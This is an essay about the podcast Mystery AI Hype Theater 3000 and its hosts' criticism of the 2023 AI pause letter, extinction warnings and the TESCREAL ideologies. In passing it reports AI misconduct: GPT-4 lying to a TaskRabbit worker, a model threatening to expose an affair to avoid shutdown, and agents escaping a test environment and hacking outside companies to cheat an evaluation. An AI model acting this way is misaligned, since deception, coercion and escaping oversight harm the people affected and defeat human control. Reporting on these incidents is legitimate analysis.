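# Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000 on existential risk, longtermism and the 2023 pause letter

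## The podcast, its hosts and the two warnings of 2023

*Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000* is a podcast about exaggerated claims for artificial intelligence. Its hosts, the linguist Emily M. Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, pick a company's blog post, a research paper or an open letter, go through it before a live audience and make fun of it. Most of their targets are promoters, such as people selling chatbots as therapists or teaching assistants. The hosts also mock people who warn that AI could end the human race, whose warnings they regard as another form of promotion. That disagreement became widely known through two public appeals in 2023. An open letter in March asked AI companies to pause for six months, and a one-sentence statement in May ranked the danger of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

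### From group chat to podcast

In *Your Guides Through the Hellscape of AI Hype*, Hendrix (2023) interviewed both hosts about how they came to the subject. Bender is a professor at the University of Washington who works in computational linguistics, the study of human language with computers. Her research includes grammar and meaning across many languages, and since about the start of 2017 she has also studied how language technology affects society. Hanna first studied social media and protest movements, then the datasets behind AI systems and the people whose labour goes into them. According to Keen On America, she holds degrees in computer science, mathematics and sociology. She is director of research at the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which the computer scientist Timnit Gebru founded after leaving Google.

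The two met on Twitter, and in 2020 Bender joined Hanna and three others who were writing papers on the data and tests that AI researchers use. One paper, led by Deb Raji, argued against the idea that a benchmark could measure general ability. Its running joke comes from a Sesame Street story in which Grover tours a museum of everything and finds a door marked "everything else", which leads out into the world. After the papers were finished, the five kept their group chat going, mostly to "collectively and quietly roll our eyes", as Bender told Hendrix.

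Bender gave a fuller account of what came next on the third-birthday episode of Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000 (2025). After someone gave a bad talk, she asked colleagues in another chat how to take apart hype that comes as a video. One of them suggested the treatment of *Mystery Science Theater 3000*, an American television comedy in which a man and his robot companions joke their way through terrible films. Bender then came across an essay by Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a Google vice president. It was listed on the website Medium as an hour's read, too long to answer in a thread of tweets. She asked who would do it as a show, and Hanna volunteered. Bender had never watched the television series, but Hanna had grown up on it. Hanna had to relearn the streaming software during the first broadcast.

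That broadcast went out on the live-video site Twitch on 31 August 2022, three months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The essay took three episodes, and the hosts had no plans beyond it. They turned the recordings into a podcast the following spring; the first instalment, Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000's *Can Machines Learn To Behave?* (2023), appeared on 31 May. DAIR streams the show on its Twitch channel and lists it as one of its projects on the page for DAIR's *Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000*. By September 2025 listeners had downloaded the show 250,000 times, about half of them in 2025, the year the hosts published their book *The AI Con*. The latest episode on the page of Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, recorded on 16 November 2026, criticises leading Democrats for courting the technology industry and "'AI safety' grifters".

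### Heckling as a method

Each episode centers on a text or video, which Bender calls the main course and the hosts call a "hype artifact". They read from it aloud, stop to object or joke, and respond to comments from the live chat. Guests often join them, including an immigration lawyer on border surveillance and a sports journalist on AI coaching. The hosts also look up the sources a text cites, and the show's spoken introduction includes the phrase "always read the footnotes". The last few minutes go to a segment called "Fresh AI Hell", which Hanna opens by improvising a song or sketch on a prompt from Bender. The hosts then move quickly through short items, which on the birthday episode included a tattooing robot, a plan for Medicare to pay AI companies a share of the claims they reject, and a Taco Bell customer who ordered 18,000 waters from an automated drive-through.

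Bender and Hanna use ridicule partly for personal reasons. Bender accepted Hendrix's suggestion that the show is therapeutic, and said that writing a line-by-line rebuttal of the Google essay would have exhausted her, but doing it aloud with a friend could be fun. At a book event, the scholar Anna Lauren Hoffmann pointed out that the characters in the television comedy have to watch bad films, and asked why Bender and Hanna do it by choice. Bender answered that everyone is subjected to the hype without having consented to it.

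The hosts also have a political reason for their ridicule, which they call "ridicule as praxis" (praxis is political action guided by theory). In This Is Hell!'s *Recognizing AI Hype and How People Can Fight Back* (2025), they compare it with pointing out that the emperor has no clothes. If a technology's standing rests on awe, laughter damages that standing in a way that a polite list of limitations would not. Hanna therefore rejects the demand that critics first admit how impressive the systems are. She told Hendrix that the systems already have legions of celebrators and that one can criticise them without joining in.

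The method has drawbacks. A listener to the birthday episode asked what to make of reports that Google's and OpenAI's models had solved most or all of the problems in that year's international collegiate programming contest. Hanna said she did not know much about the contest, then suggested brute force and solutions in the training data as explanations. Either might have been right, but she had not checked them. Bender gave a better reply, that a company cannot measure whether it is getting closer to artificial general intelligence (roughly, a system as capable as people across the board) if it never defines the term. The format also scatters the hosts' reasoning over dozens of reactions to other people's texts. Bender told Hendrix (2025), in *Taking on the AI Con*, that on the podcast they are "always pushing off of something", whereas in the book they had to state a case that stood on its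 own.

### Stochastic parrots

Much of the show's scepticism goes back to a paper from before ChatGPT. In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) asked whether language models, programs that learn from huge collections of text to predict which words come next, could get too big. They warned about energy use, citing an estimate that one training procedure had emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, against about five tonnes a year for an average person, and argued that the people least likely to benefit would suffer most from the warming. They also warned that text gathered from the internet over-represents the views of the privileged, that models repeat its slurs and stereotypes, and that nobody can document datasets of such size. Finally, they warned that fluent text would fool people, and that extremists, for instance, could use it to fill message boards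 with imaginary sympathisers. This last worry rests on a view of language that Bender has held throughout. In her view, words in use pair a form, the spelling or sound, with a meaning. A model's training data contain only the forms, so it learns only which forms tend to occur together. Human readers cannot help imagining a speaker with something to say, and they supply the missing meaning. The paper therefore likens a language model to a "stochastic" (chance-driven) parrot, which strings together bits of language by probability, "without any reference to meaning".

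This argument concerns understanding and settles less about ability than one might expect. Bender and colleagues had already granted in 2021 that a large model could "cheat its way through tests meant to require language understanding". How far such cheating can go is a separate question, and a more pressing one for anyone worried about dangerous machines. The paper also had consequences outside linguistics. The press coverage that Bender collects on the University of Washington's *Stochastic Parrots* page begins in December 2020 with Gebru's exit from Google in a dispute over the paper. In 2023, it was the first source cited in the pause letter's first footnote, as evidence that AI poses "profound risks to society and humanity".

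### The pause letter

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit founded in 2014 to steer powerful technologies away from large-scale risks, published the letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, dated 22 March 2023. It called on all AI laboratories to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to cover every key developer. If the companies could not arrange it quickly, the letter said, governments should impose a moratorium.

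The request was narrower than the word "pause" suggests. In its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), published on 31 March, the institute explained that other research could continue and existing products could stay on sale. Only a handful of companies could train anything larger than GPT-4. The institute proposed the amount of computation used in a training run as a rough measure of "more powerful". Developers were to spend the six months writing shared safety rules, with outside experts auditing them, while policymakers worked on new regulators, the tracking of large computing clusters, watermarks for synthetic content and liability for harm. The institute admitted that all this would take longer than six months.

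The institute gave some of its reasons as questions. It asked whether we should let machines flood our information channels with propaganda and whether we should automate away all the jobs. It went further in the next two questions, which were about nonhuman minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us" and the loss of control over civilisation. The institute argued that unelected technology leaders should not make such decisions, especially in a race to build systems that even their makers cannot "understand, predict, or reliably control". It also cited OpenAI's statement that independent review before training future systems might at some point be important, and replied, "That point is now".

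Institute staff wrote the letter in consultation with Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, and the heads of several non-profits. The other signatories saw it only when the institute asked them to sign. Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatories by 29 March, including Elon Musk and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak. By 5 May there were 27,565. The list also includes the historian Yuval Noah Harari; Emad Mostaque, then head of the image-generation company Stability AI; Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models; and the economist Daron Acemoglu. Bender and Hanna filed Acemoglu's rejection of the "stochastic parrots" framing under Fresh AI Hell in November 2026. Someone leaked the letter before its release, and pranksters added the names of people who had never signed.

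### The extinction statement

Two months later, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, issued a much shorter warning. Its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), dated 30 May, presented a single sentence: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." The center kept it brief on purpose. In the preamble to its *Statement on AI Risk*, it explains that people find it difficult to voice concern about the most severe dangers, and that it wanted experts who shared the concern to know how many others did.

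*A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023) reported that more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed the statement. Bengio and Russell also signed this appeal, as did Geoffrey Hinton, another Turing Award winner. The heads of the three leading laboratories signed too: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Meta's leaders did not. Altman's name does not appear among the pause letter's prominent signatories, although the institute had cited an interview in which he admitted to being a little scared of his own technology. The difference arises because the letter would have obliged OpenAI to stop training its next model, while the statement names no policy, deadline or company.

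The two texts also describe different dangers. An existential risk, or x-risk, is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. Such a collapse could happen even if many people survived, for example if machines took lasting control of the world. The extinction statement covers only extinction. The body of the pause letter never mentions extinction, and it lists loss of control alongside propaganda and unemployment, which are not existential risks by this definition.

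Bender and Hanna discussed the letter on 7 April 2023. In their notes to that episode, Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000's *A GPT-4 Fanfiction Novella* (2023), they describe the letter as "criti-hype heavy" and advise listeners to check its citations. Criti-hype is Lee Vinsel's word for criticism that warns about a technology while accepting and spreading inflated claims about it. Suppose a company claims that its camera can spot criminals by their faces, and a critic warns that such a camera would bring a police state. The warning is free advertising for the company if the camera can't do this, but true if it can, so calling it criti-hype requires evidence about the camera.

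The hosts make three independent arguments against warnings of extinction. They argue that the warnings are themselves hype, because saying a product could kill everyone still presents it as powerful. They trace the warnings to an ideology called TESCREAL, an acronym that Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres coined for a bundle of beliefs about humanity's technological future. They also argue that fear of a future catastrophe distracts the public and lawmakers from the people AI products are harming now.

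## The argument that the pause letter was hype

Bender and Hanna spent most of their 7 April 2023 episode on two documents about GPT-4 before reaching the pause letter. These were OpenAI's "system card", which described the model's risks and how the company had tested for them, and *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, a 154-page paper by Microsoft researchers on their early experiments with the model. The hosts discussed the letter for only a few minutes, so most of their case against it consists of objections to the evidence they found by following its footnotes.

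### Following the footnotes

The letter's first footnote, which lists the stochastic parrots paper first, supports a claim about AI systems with "human-competitive intelligence". In the Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000 transcript, Bender objected that she and her co-authors were writing about large language models, not human-competitive intelligence. Of the other entries, Hanna thought a survey by DeepMind researchers came close to the hosts' own concerns. She put nearly all the rest, apart from a paper on the labour market, under existential risk or alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend. These included work by Stuart Russell and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote the book *Superintelligence*. Bender said she hated appearing next to Bostrom.

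In footnote 3, the letter cites the Sparks paper and OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 to support a bolder claim, that AI systems "are now becoming human-competitive at general tasks". Neither had been peer reviewed, and both came from companies with a financial interest in the model. Bender called the first a "fan fiction novella" and said the second was equally unspecific. She also pointed out that the Sparks paper took its definition of intelligence from a 1994 editorial defending claims about race and IQ. Her main scientific complaint was that the paper lacked construct validity, meaning nobody had shown that its tests measured what the researchers said they did. A bar exam, for instance, checks whether a person has learned what a lawyer needs to know. A language model may pass the same exam for other reasons, and nobody had shown that its score corresponds to anything useful.

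The hosts were right about footnote 3, which cites two interested parties as support. They did less well with footnote 1. Although they tell listeners to always read the footnotes, Hanna said she had not read the DeepMind survey, and neither host had read Bostrom's book or wanted to. The names in a footnote may show where an argument comes from, but the hosts needed to read the argument to judge whether it works.

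### The TaskRabbit story

The most famous passage of the system card describes a test by the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that examined whether GPT-4 could copy itself and gather resources without help. In the card's example, the model messages a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs, to ask for help with a CAPTCHA, the picture puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. The worker jokingly asks whether it is a robot. Prompted to reason out loud, the model writes that it should not reveal that it is a robot and should make up an excuse. It then tells the worker that it has a vision impairment.

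Hanna took the words "illustrative example" to mean that the model "didn't even do it". That goes too far, since the card describes the example as a task that the center conducted using the model. Bender's objection was stronger. A language model returns text in response to text, and the card omits what the researchers typed and leaves unclear who sent the messages, so readers cannot tell how much of the deception came from the model and how much from the people steering it. The Future of Life Institute nevertheless used the story in its FAQ as evidence of danger, though it wrote only that GPT-4 "could be prompted into tricking" a worker. The hosts did not discuss the card's overall result, which was that the center had found GPT-4 ineffective at replicating on its own. A company trying to advertise a frightening product would have had little reason to publish that finding.

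OpenAI also explained in the card why later systems might behave worse. A system cannot finish its task if someone switches it off, and often cannot finish it without money or computing power. A planner with almost any goal therefore has a reason to stay running and gather resources, even if nobody gave it those aims. Bender connected this with a dispute on Twitter over whether machines that never evolved could have a survival instinct, and said that she could not "even enter into the frame" of that dispute. But OpenAI's argument depends on a system making long-term plans and carrying them out well, not on its having an instinct. The hosts' real disagreement with OpenAI was over whether a language model could ever become such a system.

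### What the critics shared with the letter

Bender had already gone through the letter in a Twitter thread soon after its release. She found it dripping with hype, but she supported its demands for watermarks on synthetic media and for legal liability, provided that the liability fell on people and companies. She objected to the phrase "AI-caused harm" because it hides the people who decide to deploy a system. She agreed that the laboratories were in an out-of-control race but denied that any of them was building a "digital mind".

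On 31 March she replied jointly with Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, her listed co-authors on the parrots paper. DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* traces the harms of AI to "the acts of people and corporations deploying automated systems". It asks regulators to concentrate on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices. It endorses the letter's call for watermarking, which the four say they had proposed in 2021. It also agrees that unelected technology leaders should not decide such matters, and adds that academics who depend on Silicon Valley's money should not decide them either. It argues that fearmongering about imaginary minds overshadowed the letter's good recommendations.

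Both sides, then, wanted governments to regulate the AI companies, and both thought the companies were moving recklessly. The critics' quarrel was with the reason the letter gave. Their argument has two premises:

1. The letter overstates what AI systems can do.
2. Overstating what the systems can do helps the people who sell them.

If both are true, the letter works as advertising even if everyone who signed it meant it as a warning. That is the charge of criti-hype, but the hosts often went further and alleged bad faith. In the introduction they recorded for the podcast, Bender called the letter "inherently disingenuous" and attributed it to "the very people poised to profit". Hanna begged technology journalists to ask who was signing and who was getting rich, and named "your Musks" and "your Altmans".

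### Did the letter overstate the systems?

Some claims about AI in March 2023 were certainly exaggerated. The hosts read out a tweet in which Senator Chris Murphy said that ChatGPT had decided to teach itself advanced chemistry, and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell told him that he was dangerously misinformed. The letter's claim that existing systems were becoming human-competitive at general tasks was milder, but it too went beyond what footnote 3 could support. The Future of Life Institute was more careful about the future. It wrote in its FAQ that it knew of no natural law that would rule out machines matching the best humans at almost any task, and that "perhaps we, and many others, are wrong about this". Such a forecast can be tested only against later evidence.

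The hosts have conceded nothing since. In the May 2026 episode *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole*, Bender and Hanna (2026) played clips from a panel that Senator Bernie Sanders had held on AI and extinction. One panellist, the AI researcher David Krueger, said he would be surprised if superintelligence, an AI vastly smarter than humans, took another twenty years. Bender said she would be surprised too, "'cause I think it's never gonna happen!" She gave no argument for "never" on the episode. The closest thing in her published work is the argument about form and meaning, but that concerns what a model understands, and a program could break into a bank's computers without understanding language in Bender's sense.

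Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, then described an Anthropic experiment in which researchers let an AI learn that it would be shut down at five o'clock. The AI found emails showing that the executive responsible was having an affair, and it wrote to him threatening to expose the affair. Nathalie Maréchal, the hosts' guest, asked whether there was any evidence that this had happened. Bender said that Anthropic "did some interactive fiction with Claude" and that a sequence of tokens resembling the story came out. She is right about the set-up, since Anthropic had invented the executive and the affair. But whether the result is harmless depends on what the model has access to, because the same text sent from a real email account would be a real threat.

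Bender partly conceded this earlier in the episode. She described AI agents, which are language models with access to other software, as text machines that people hook up "so that you can have random actions taken in the world". Fortune (2026) reported that in July 2026 an agent running on two OpenAI models broke out of its closed test environment, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in order to cheat on an internal evaluation. "Random" is a poor description of an attack that served the agent's task. CSIS's *Three More AI Hacking Incidents, and a Push to 'Pace the Frontier'*, a podcast episode from a Washington think tank, covers Anthropic's later disclosure that its own models had hacked into another company in three incidents during cyber tests. Casey Newton of Platformer, whose fiancé works at Anthropic, quoted a Reuters report that an OpenAI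 agent had left notes on how agents could free themselves from the company's constraints. Reuters could not establish whether the notes were connected to the attack.

Bender and Hanna discussed the incident on 3 August 2026, in an episode called *Rumors of a Singularity Have Been Grossly Exaggerated*. The show notes put "cyber incident" in quotation marks and criticize Altman's interpretation of it. Days after the disclosure, he had announced that humanity was "in the singularity", a supposed point at which machines improve beyond human control or comprehension. The notes accuse some media outlets of helping him advance that story, and mock "mathy maths combusting into consciousness". Altman's remark deserved the mockery, but rejecting the singularity and machine consciousness doesn't explain the intrusion, which Hugging Face itself confirmed.

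Another sceptic, Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, told PBS that OpenAI had built agents able to exploit computer systems, given them an impossible task, and run them in an insecure environment with no monitoring. Riemer and Peter (2026), in *Sam Altman says we’re ‘in the singularity’ with AI*, likewise blame a failure of security governance and see no superintelligence emerging. This supports the hosts' insistence that people are responsible, but it does little for the claim that the letter overstated the technology, because their explanation requires that the agents really could break into another company. The letter had also warned of something rather close to careless developers running capable systems they could not reliably control.

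It is possible to criticise exaggerated language about an event without denying the event, as the neuroscientist Anil Seth did. He objected when the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel described the agents as a series of "secret AI civilizations", but accepted in a post that they "did unexpectedly bad things". Marcus (2026) quotes the post with approval in *Dwarkesh Patels's wildly popular but dangerously misleading account*.

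How fast the systems are improving is harder to settle. On the Sanders panel, Krueger said that the leading companies were using AI to write almost all their code and were trying to automate their research. Hanna called this "bullshit" and asked for the evidence. Jack Clark of Anthropic wrote in a newsletter that there was at least a 60% chance that, by the end of 2028, AI research would need no humans and a system could plausibly build its own successor. Hanna said such numbers came "out of absolutely nowhere". Her request for evidence was reasonable, particularly when the forecaster works for one of the companies. But she also needed evidence to call Krueger's claim false, and she offered none about how the companies write their code.

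The hosts have a stronger case on benchmarks. Clark had pointed to SWE-bench, a test of whether a model can fix real software problems, on which the best score had risen from 2% in late 2023 to 93.9% in 2026. Hanna denied that this showed anything about work outside the test, and Bender added that the answers might have been in the training data. Hanna also complained that companies typically create the benchmarks themselves and then announce how well they did.

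These objections should make readers wary of forecasting superintelligence from rising scores alone, but they do not show that the systems are weak. If a score is a poor guide to how well a model does work outside the test, it cannot show that the model does that work badly. The break-in at Hugging Face is also evidence of capability that does not depend on what SWE-bench measures.

### Who gains from the warning?

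Musk is the hosts' best example of a signatory with something to sell. He had incorporated his AI company, xAI, about two weeks before the date on the letter, and he had given the Future of Life Institute $10 million in 2015. A pause on training anything larger than GPT-4 would have held back his rivals while he hired. That is a good reason to distrust Musk, but he would have benefited from the delay whether or not the letter made anyone's product look powerful. Altman is a bad example because he never signed the letter.

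Musk and his fellow executives were not typical of the people who signed the letter. For *Why They're Worried* (2023), Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) emailed the first hundred signatories with public email addresses and nearly all the early ones from MIT. Their 143 emails led to 37 contributions, including 21 interviews. The participants came from five continents and included retired academics, law professors and chief executives. Participants checked how the paper represented them before it was published.

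Almost none had signed in the hope of an actual six-month pause, and a large majority did not envision the apocalypse that parts of the letter describe. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line" but signed because he saw it as the first public statement from many technology leaders that AI was too important to leave to the free market. The psychiatry professor Peter Reiner thought the letter would give companies "some cover" for being cautious. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, wanted regulators to act and compared the industry's habits to moving fast and breaking things on a railway. Others worried about propaganda, cloned voices in fake kidnappings, lost jobs and people growing attached to chatbots. A few, such as the programmer James Koppel, cared most about extinction.

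The sample is small, and about three quarters of the people contacted did not take part. People with a financial motive might also not mention it to two students. Even so, these answers make it hard to see the signatories as salesmen. Many of them shared Bender's and Hanna's complaints. The interviews also weaken the letter, and the hosts could have made more of this. If most of the experts who signed early did not believe the apocalyptic passages, their signatures are poor evidence for those passages.

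The Future of Life Institute, which wrote the letter, does not sell AI models. In its FAQ, it said it believed the laboratories would themselves like a pause but feared losing ground to one another. Its later demands became harder to reconcile with advertising. In October 2025 it called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and strong public support. Bender and Hanna (2025), in *Drag It All To Hell*, filed that appeal under Fresh AI Hell, yet a prohibition would outlaw the product that several laboratories openly say they want to build. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Yoshua Bengio (October 2026), whom the institute had consulted on the pause letter, urged safety-minded employees to resign, which is not something companies usually encourage to promote themselves.

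The suspicion fits the companies' own statements much better. On the 2023 episode, Bender noticed that OpenAI had listed "acceleration" among GPT-4's risks, because its release might push other companies to race. OpenAI released the model anyway and, as she read it, offered itself as a guide to racing carefully. Altman's singularity remark also fits, since he went on to call what was coming "awesome for the world". Fortune noted that some people had labelled the Hugging Face attack a marketing stunt, but Forlini (2026), in *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis*, reported within weeks that the affair was costing OpenAI millions.

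A defender of the hosts could reply that motives don't matter, because sincere people can also produce criti-hype, and a call to ban superintelligence still gives investors the impression that it is coming. This is a fair reply, but the charge of hype then depends on whether the warnings are exaggerated, as with the crime-spotting camera.

A company's motive to exaggerate doesn't settle whether its product is dangerous. Suppose a company would call its product dangerous whether or not it was. The announcement is then equally likely in either case, so hearing it should not change a listener's estimate of the danger. It would be evidence of safety only if the company were more likely to make it when the product was harmless. The motive is a reason to discount the company's word and look for other evidence, but not a reason to think the product is safe. If having something to sell were evidence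 against a claim, it would count equally against the claims of Bender and Hanna, who have a book to sell.

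## Longtermism, effective altruism and the TESCREAL critique

Bender and Hanna object to both the beliefs and the motives of the people who warn of extinction. On the Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000 episode about the pause letter, Bender dismissed one of OpenAI's citations as "just some longtermist bullshit". The hosts also use a broader label, TESCREAL, for seven beliefs and movements that in their view explain both the fear of AI and the rush to build it.

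### Seven ideologies in one acronym

Gebru and Torres coined the acronym to save space. They were writing a paper about the people behind the pursuit of artificial general intelligence (AGI). As they recall in Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, they kept having to stop and list each person's affiliations. Torres's example is Nick Bostrom, a transhumanist who took part in the extropian movement of the 1990s and helped found longtermism. His institute at Oxford also shared offices with the main effective altruist organisation. The seven parts, roughly as Torres defines them there and as Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, a critical essay in the magazine *Asterisk*, defines them, are:

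- Transhumanism: using technology to enhance people radically, for instance with indefinitely long lives.
- Extropianism: the first organised transhumanist movement, which hoped for boundless expansion.
- Singularitarianism: the expectation that AI will soon improve itself until it far surpasses us.
- Cosmism: spreading through space and re-engineering the universe.
- Rationalism: a community around the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky that tries to reason and decide better.
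- Effective altruism: a movement that uses evidence and reason to find and fund the ways of doing the most good.
- Longtermism: the view that improving the far future, with its possibly vast number of people, is a key moral priority.

Effective altruists became known for "earning to give", taking a highly paid job in order to donate part of the salary. Some of their money pays for malaria nets and some for research on AI risk. Longtermists owe much to Bostrom, who introduced the term "existential risk" in 2002, according to Current Affairs' *The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”* (2021). The strong form of their view, as the Munich research centre global dis:connect outlines it, is that in the most significant decisions people face today, the best option is best because of its effects on the far future. People can care about future generations without going that far,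 as in Brennan's example of someone who accepts higher petrol prices now to keep an island above water a century from now.

### From eugenics to general AI

Jaiswal's *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2025) summarises a 2024 paper of the same title by Gebru and Torres in the journal *First Monday*. Gebru and Torres begin with eugenics, the attempt to improve the human stock. Francis Galton and his followers wanted people with traits they prized to have more children, and people they considered unfit to have fewer. From the 1990s, a second wave hoped to improve people within a single generation through genetic engineering and other technology. Transhumanism connects the two waves. The biologist Julian Huxley popularised the word in 1957 and soon afterwards became president of Britain's Eugenics Society.

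In the Truthdig conversation, Torres explains how the hope of producing the best possible humans through breeding or technology led to the hope of creating a superior species, since there seemed to be no reason to stop at humans. Gebru found the same hope in Ben Goertzel, who co-edited the first book on AGI in 2007 and wrote a cosmist manifesto. In her account, he wants AGI in order to create beings that are no longer human.

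Gebru and Torres also point to connections among living people. They criticise prominent figures for supporting the work of Charles Murray, co-author of *The Bell Curve*, a 1994 book that attributed inequality partly to racial differences in IQ. In *Eugenics in the Twenty-First Century*, Torres (2023) recalls coming across a 1996 email in which Bostrom, then a graduate student, asserted that black people were less intelligent than white people and used a racial slur. Bostrom apologised in 2023 and repudiated the email.

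Gebru and Torres also name eight current or former billionaires, including Elon Musk, Sam Altman, the Skype engineer Jaan Tallinn and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who together have put tens of billions of dollars into the TESCREAL bundle. That total combines money with opposed purposes, since Andreessen campaigns against slowing AI down and Tallinn funds work on preventing a catastrophe. But Tallinn was also an early investor in DeepMind and Anthropic, which is the kind of overlap Gebru and Torres have in mind.

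They conclude that these ideologies drive the race to build AGI, even though many people in the race do not hold them. The history of the leading companies partly supports this. Gebru notes, for example, that Anthropic received hundreds of millions of dollars from effective altruists. Hanna suggested a different explanation when Hendrix interviewed her in July 2023. She described faith in AI as an ideology that sits on top of the huge sums flowing into the field, and said, "Pick your ideological structure that you want". If she was right, investors would have found another ideology if these had not existed. The Chinese company DeepSeek also states AGI as its goal, and it is hard to trace that goal to these ideologies.

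One argument in the paper does not depend on history. In the abstract, which the Center for Genetics and Society reprinted, Gebru and Torres write that engineers can evaluate a system with a specific application but cannot properly test an undefined one, such as AGI, for safety. A crash test, for example, works because everybody knows what a car is for. This is a serious objection to building AGI, and many people who fear extinction would agree with it, because they also doubt that anyone can check such a system before switching it on.

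### The definition in the Sparks paper

Bender found a much more direct connection with race science in the 1994 editorial behind the Sparks paper's definition of intelligence. The psychologist Linda Gottfredson wrote it, with 52 signatories, and the *Wall Street Journal* published it on 13 December, during the controversy over *The Bell Curve*. Bender said she had at first hoped that the psychologists were correcting the book, but they asserted that IQ tests were not biased against black Americans and that black and Hispanic people's scores clustered lower than white people's. Bender replied that the testing situation itself measures how comfortable someone is with the way white middle-class families talk.

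Hanna told Hendrix that the paper's lead author had since got in touch and that the reference was gone. Bender doubted that the show deserved the credit, because she had also been complaining on Twitter. Hanna thought that the correction missed the point and that the researchers were still lending respectability to the study of IQ, which has eugenic origins.

The hosts were right to complain, since researchers who rest a paper on a definition should be able to defend its source. But the definition lists abilities such as reasoning, planning and learning from experience, and contains nothing about race. Bender's remark on the episode that "if you scratch an AI practitioner, you find a racist" is a much broader claim, which one footnote cannot support.

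The origin of an idea also does not settle whether it is true. Karl Pearson and Ronald Fisher, who built much of modern statistics, were committed eugenicists, yet sociologists still use their correlation coefficients and significance tests. Gebru and Torres could answer that a bad origin is a reason to check whether the old assumptions persist. One of them may, since people who expect superintelligence often talk as if all minds could be ranked on a single scale, much as IQ ranks people. But the fear of AI does not depend on that scale. A program better than people at breaking into computers and planning could be dangerous even if no single number described its intelligence.

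### Doomers and boosters

On 1 April 2024 Gebru took Bender's place on the podcast to read Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" with Hanna. Andreessen calls AI a universal problem solver and lists existential risk among enemy ideas. He argues that slowing AI down will cause deaths that AI could have prevented, which he calls a form of murder. Gebru nevertheless described his quarrel with people who want a pause as infighting in a family she did not want to be close to. She predicted that the two sides would talk it over at a party and shake hands over a few million dollars.

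Bender and Hanna make the same comparison in *The AI Con*. They treat doomers, who expect AI to bring catastrophe, and boosters, who expect it to bring abundance, as two sides of one belief, because both think enormously powerful machines are coming. Torres told Truthdig's audience that the two camps imagine the same utopia of digital life, space colonies and immortality, and differ mainly over how likely AGI is to kill everybody. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* page quotes Torres calling accelerationists' and effective altruists' visions of the future "more or less identical". Andreessen described himself as a "TESCREAList" on his Twitter profile for a while.

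Brennan accepts part of this. A medieval peasant listening to Republicans and Democrats would notice how much they agree on, such as choosing leaders by vote. Similarly, Yudkowsky and Andreessen both assume that human minds are not unique and that AI will help shape the future. But Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research indefinitely because he expects a general AI to wipe out humanity. Two people can agree entirely about what a technology is for and still disagree about whether it is dangerous, and anyone it could harm needs to know which of them is right.

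Brennan mainly objects that Torres treats anyone who holds one of the seven beliefs as if they held them all. Many effective altruists worry about AI without wanting to become posthuman or settle space. Gebru and Torres can answer that their claim concerns the ideologies behind the race, and they acknowledge that many participants do not share them. Discussions on the podcast tend to omit this qualification.

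In *AGI*, Bender and Hanna (2025) read *AI 2027*, a scenario that five authors had published that April. In the story, a fictional company called OpenBrain builds AI systems that speed up AI research, and each generation helps to build the next. "They're TESCREALists. We should not be surprised," Bender said of the five. Hanna criticized one of them, the blogger Scott Alexander, for linking to a newsletter whose writer she called a eugenicist. *AI 2027* had asked critics to state their disagreements publicly so that people could check later who was right. Hanna replied that she did not want to debate people whose every assumption was "batshit", and Bender said the show's purpose was to ridicule them.

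As a result, the hosts missed a good point. They read out a footnote predicting that coding agents would score 85% on the SWE-bench Verified test by mid-2025. The best models that summer scored about 75%, so the hosts could have shown that the forecast was too optimistic if they had waited for the results.

Bender did make one argument about the text of AI 2027, which tells readers who dislike the word "understands" to substitute "behaves as if it understands". She objected that the difference matters because people treat text differently once they know that no mind produced it. Her point is a good reason to distrust a chatbot's advice, but it matters less for OpenBrain's agents, which write and run code.

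In December 2025 the hosts devoted another episode to a new definition of AGI. They have plenty to criticize, because the companies building AGI do not agree on what it is, as Globaïa's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race* points out. But a program could do great damage before people agreed on whether it was AGI.

### Ten to the 58 people

Bender has mocked longtermists for worrying about "10 to the 58" future people. The figure comes from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the one neither host wanted to read. Bostrom asked how many lives the reachable universe could hold if people existed as simulated minds on computers. He estimated it like this:

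1. Spacecraft travelling close to the speed of light could reach about 10²⁰ stars before the expansion of the universe carried the rest out of range.
2. A computer powered by a whole star could perform about 10⁴⁷ operations per second, which makes 10⁶⁷ for all the stars together.
3. A typical star shines for about 10¹⁸ seconds, so the total is 10⁸⁵ operations.
4. Simulating one brain might take 10¹⁸ operations per second. A century has about 3 × 10⁹ seconds, so one life needs roughly 10²⁷ operations.
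5. Dividing 10⁸⁵ by 10²⁷ gives 10⁵⁸ lives.

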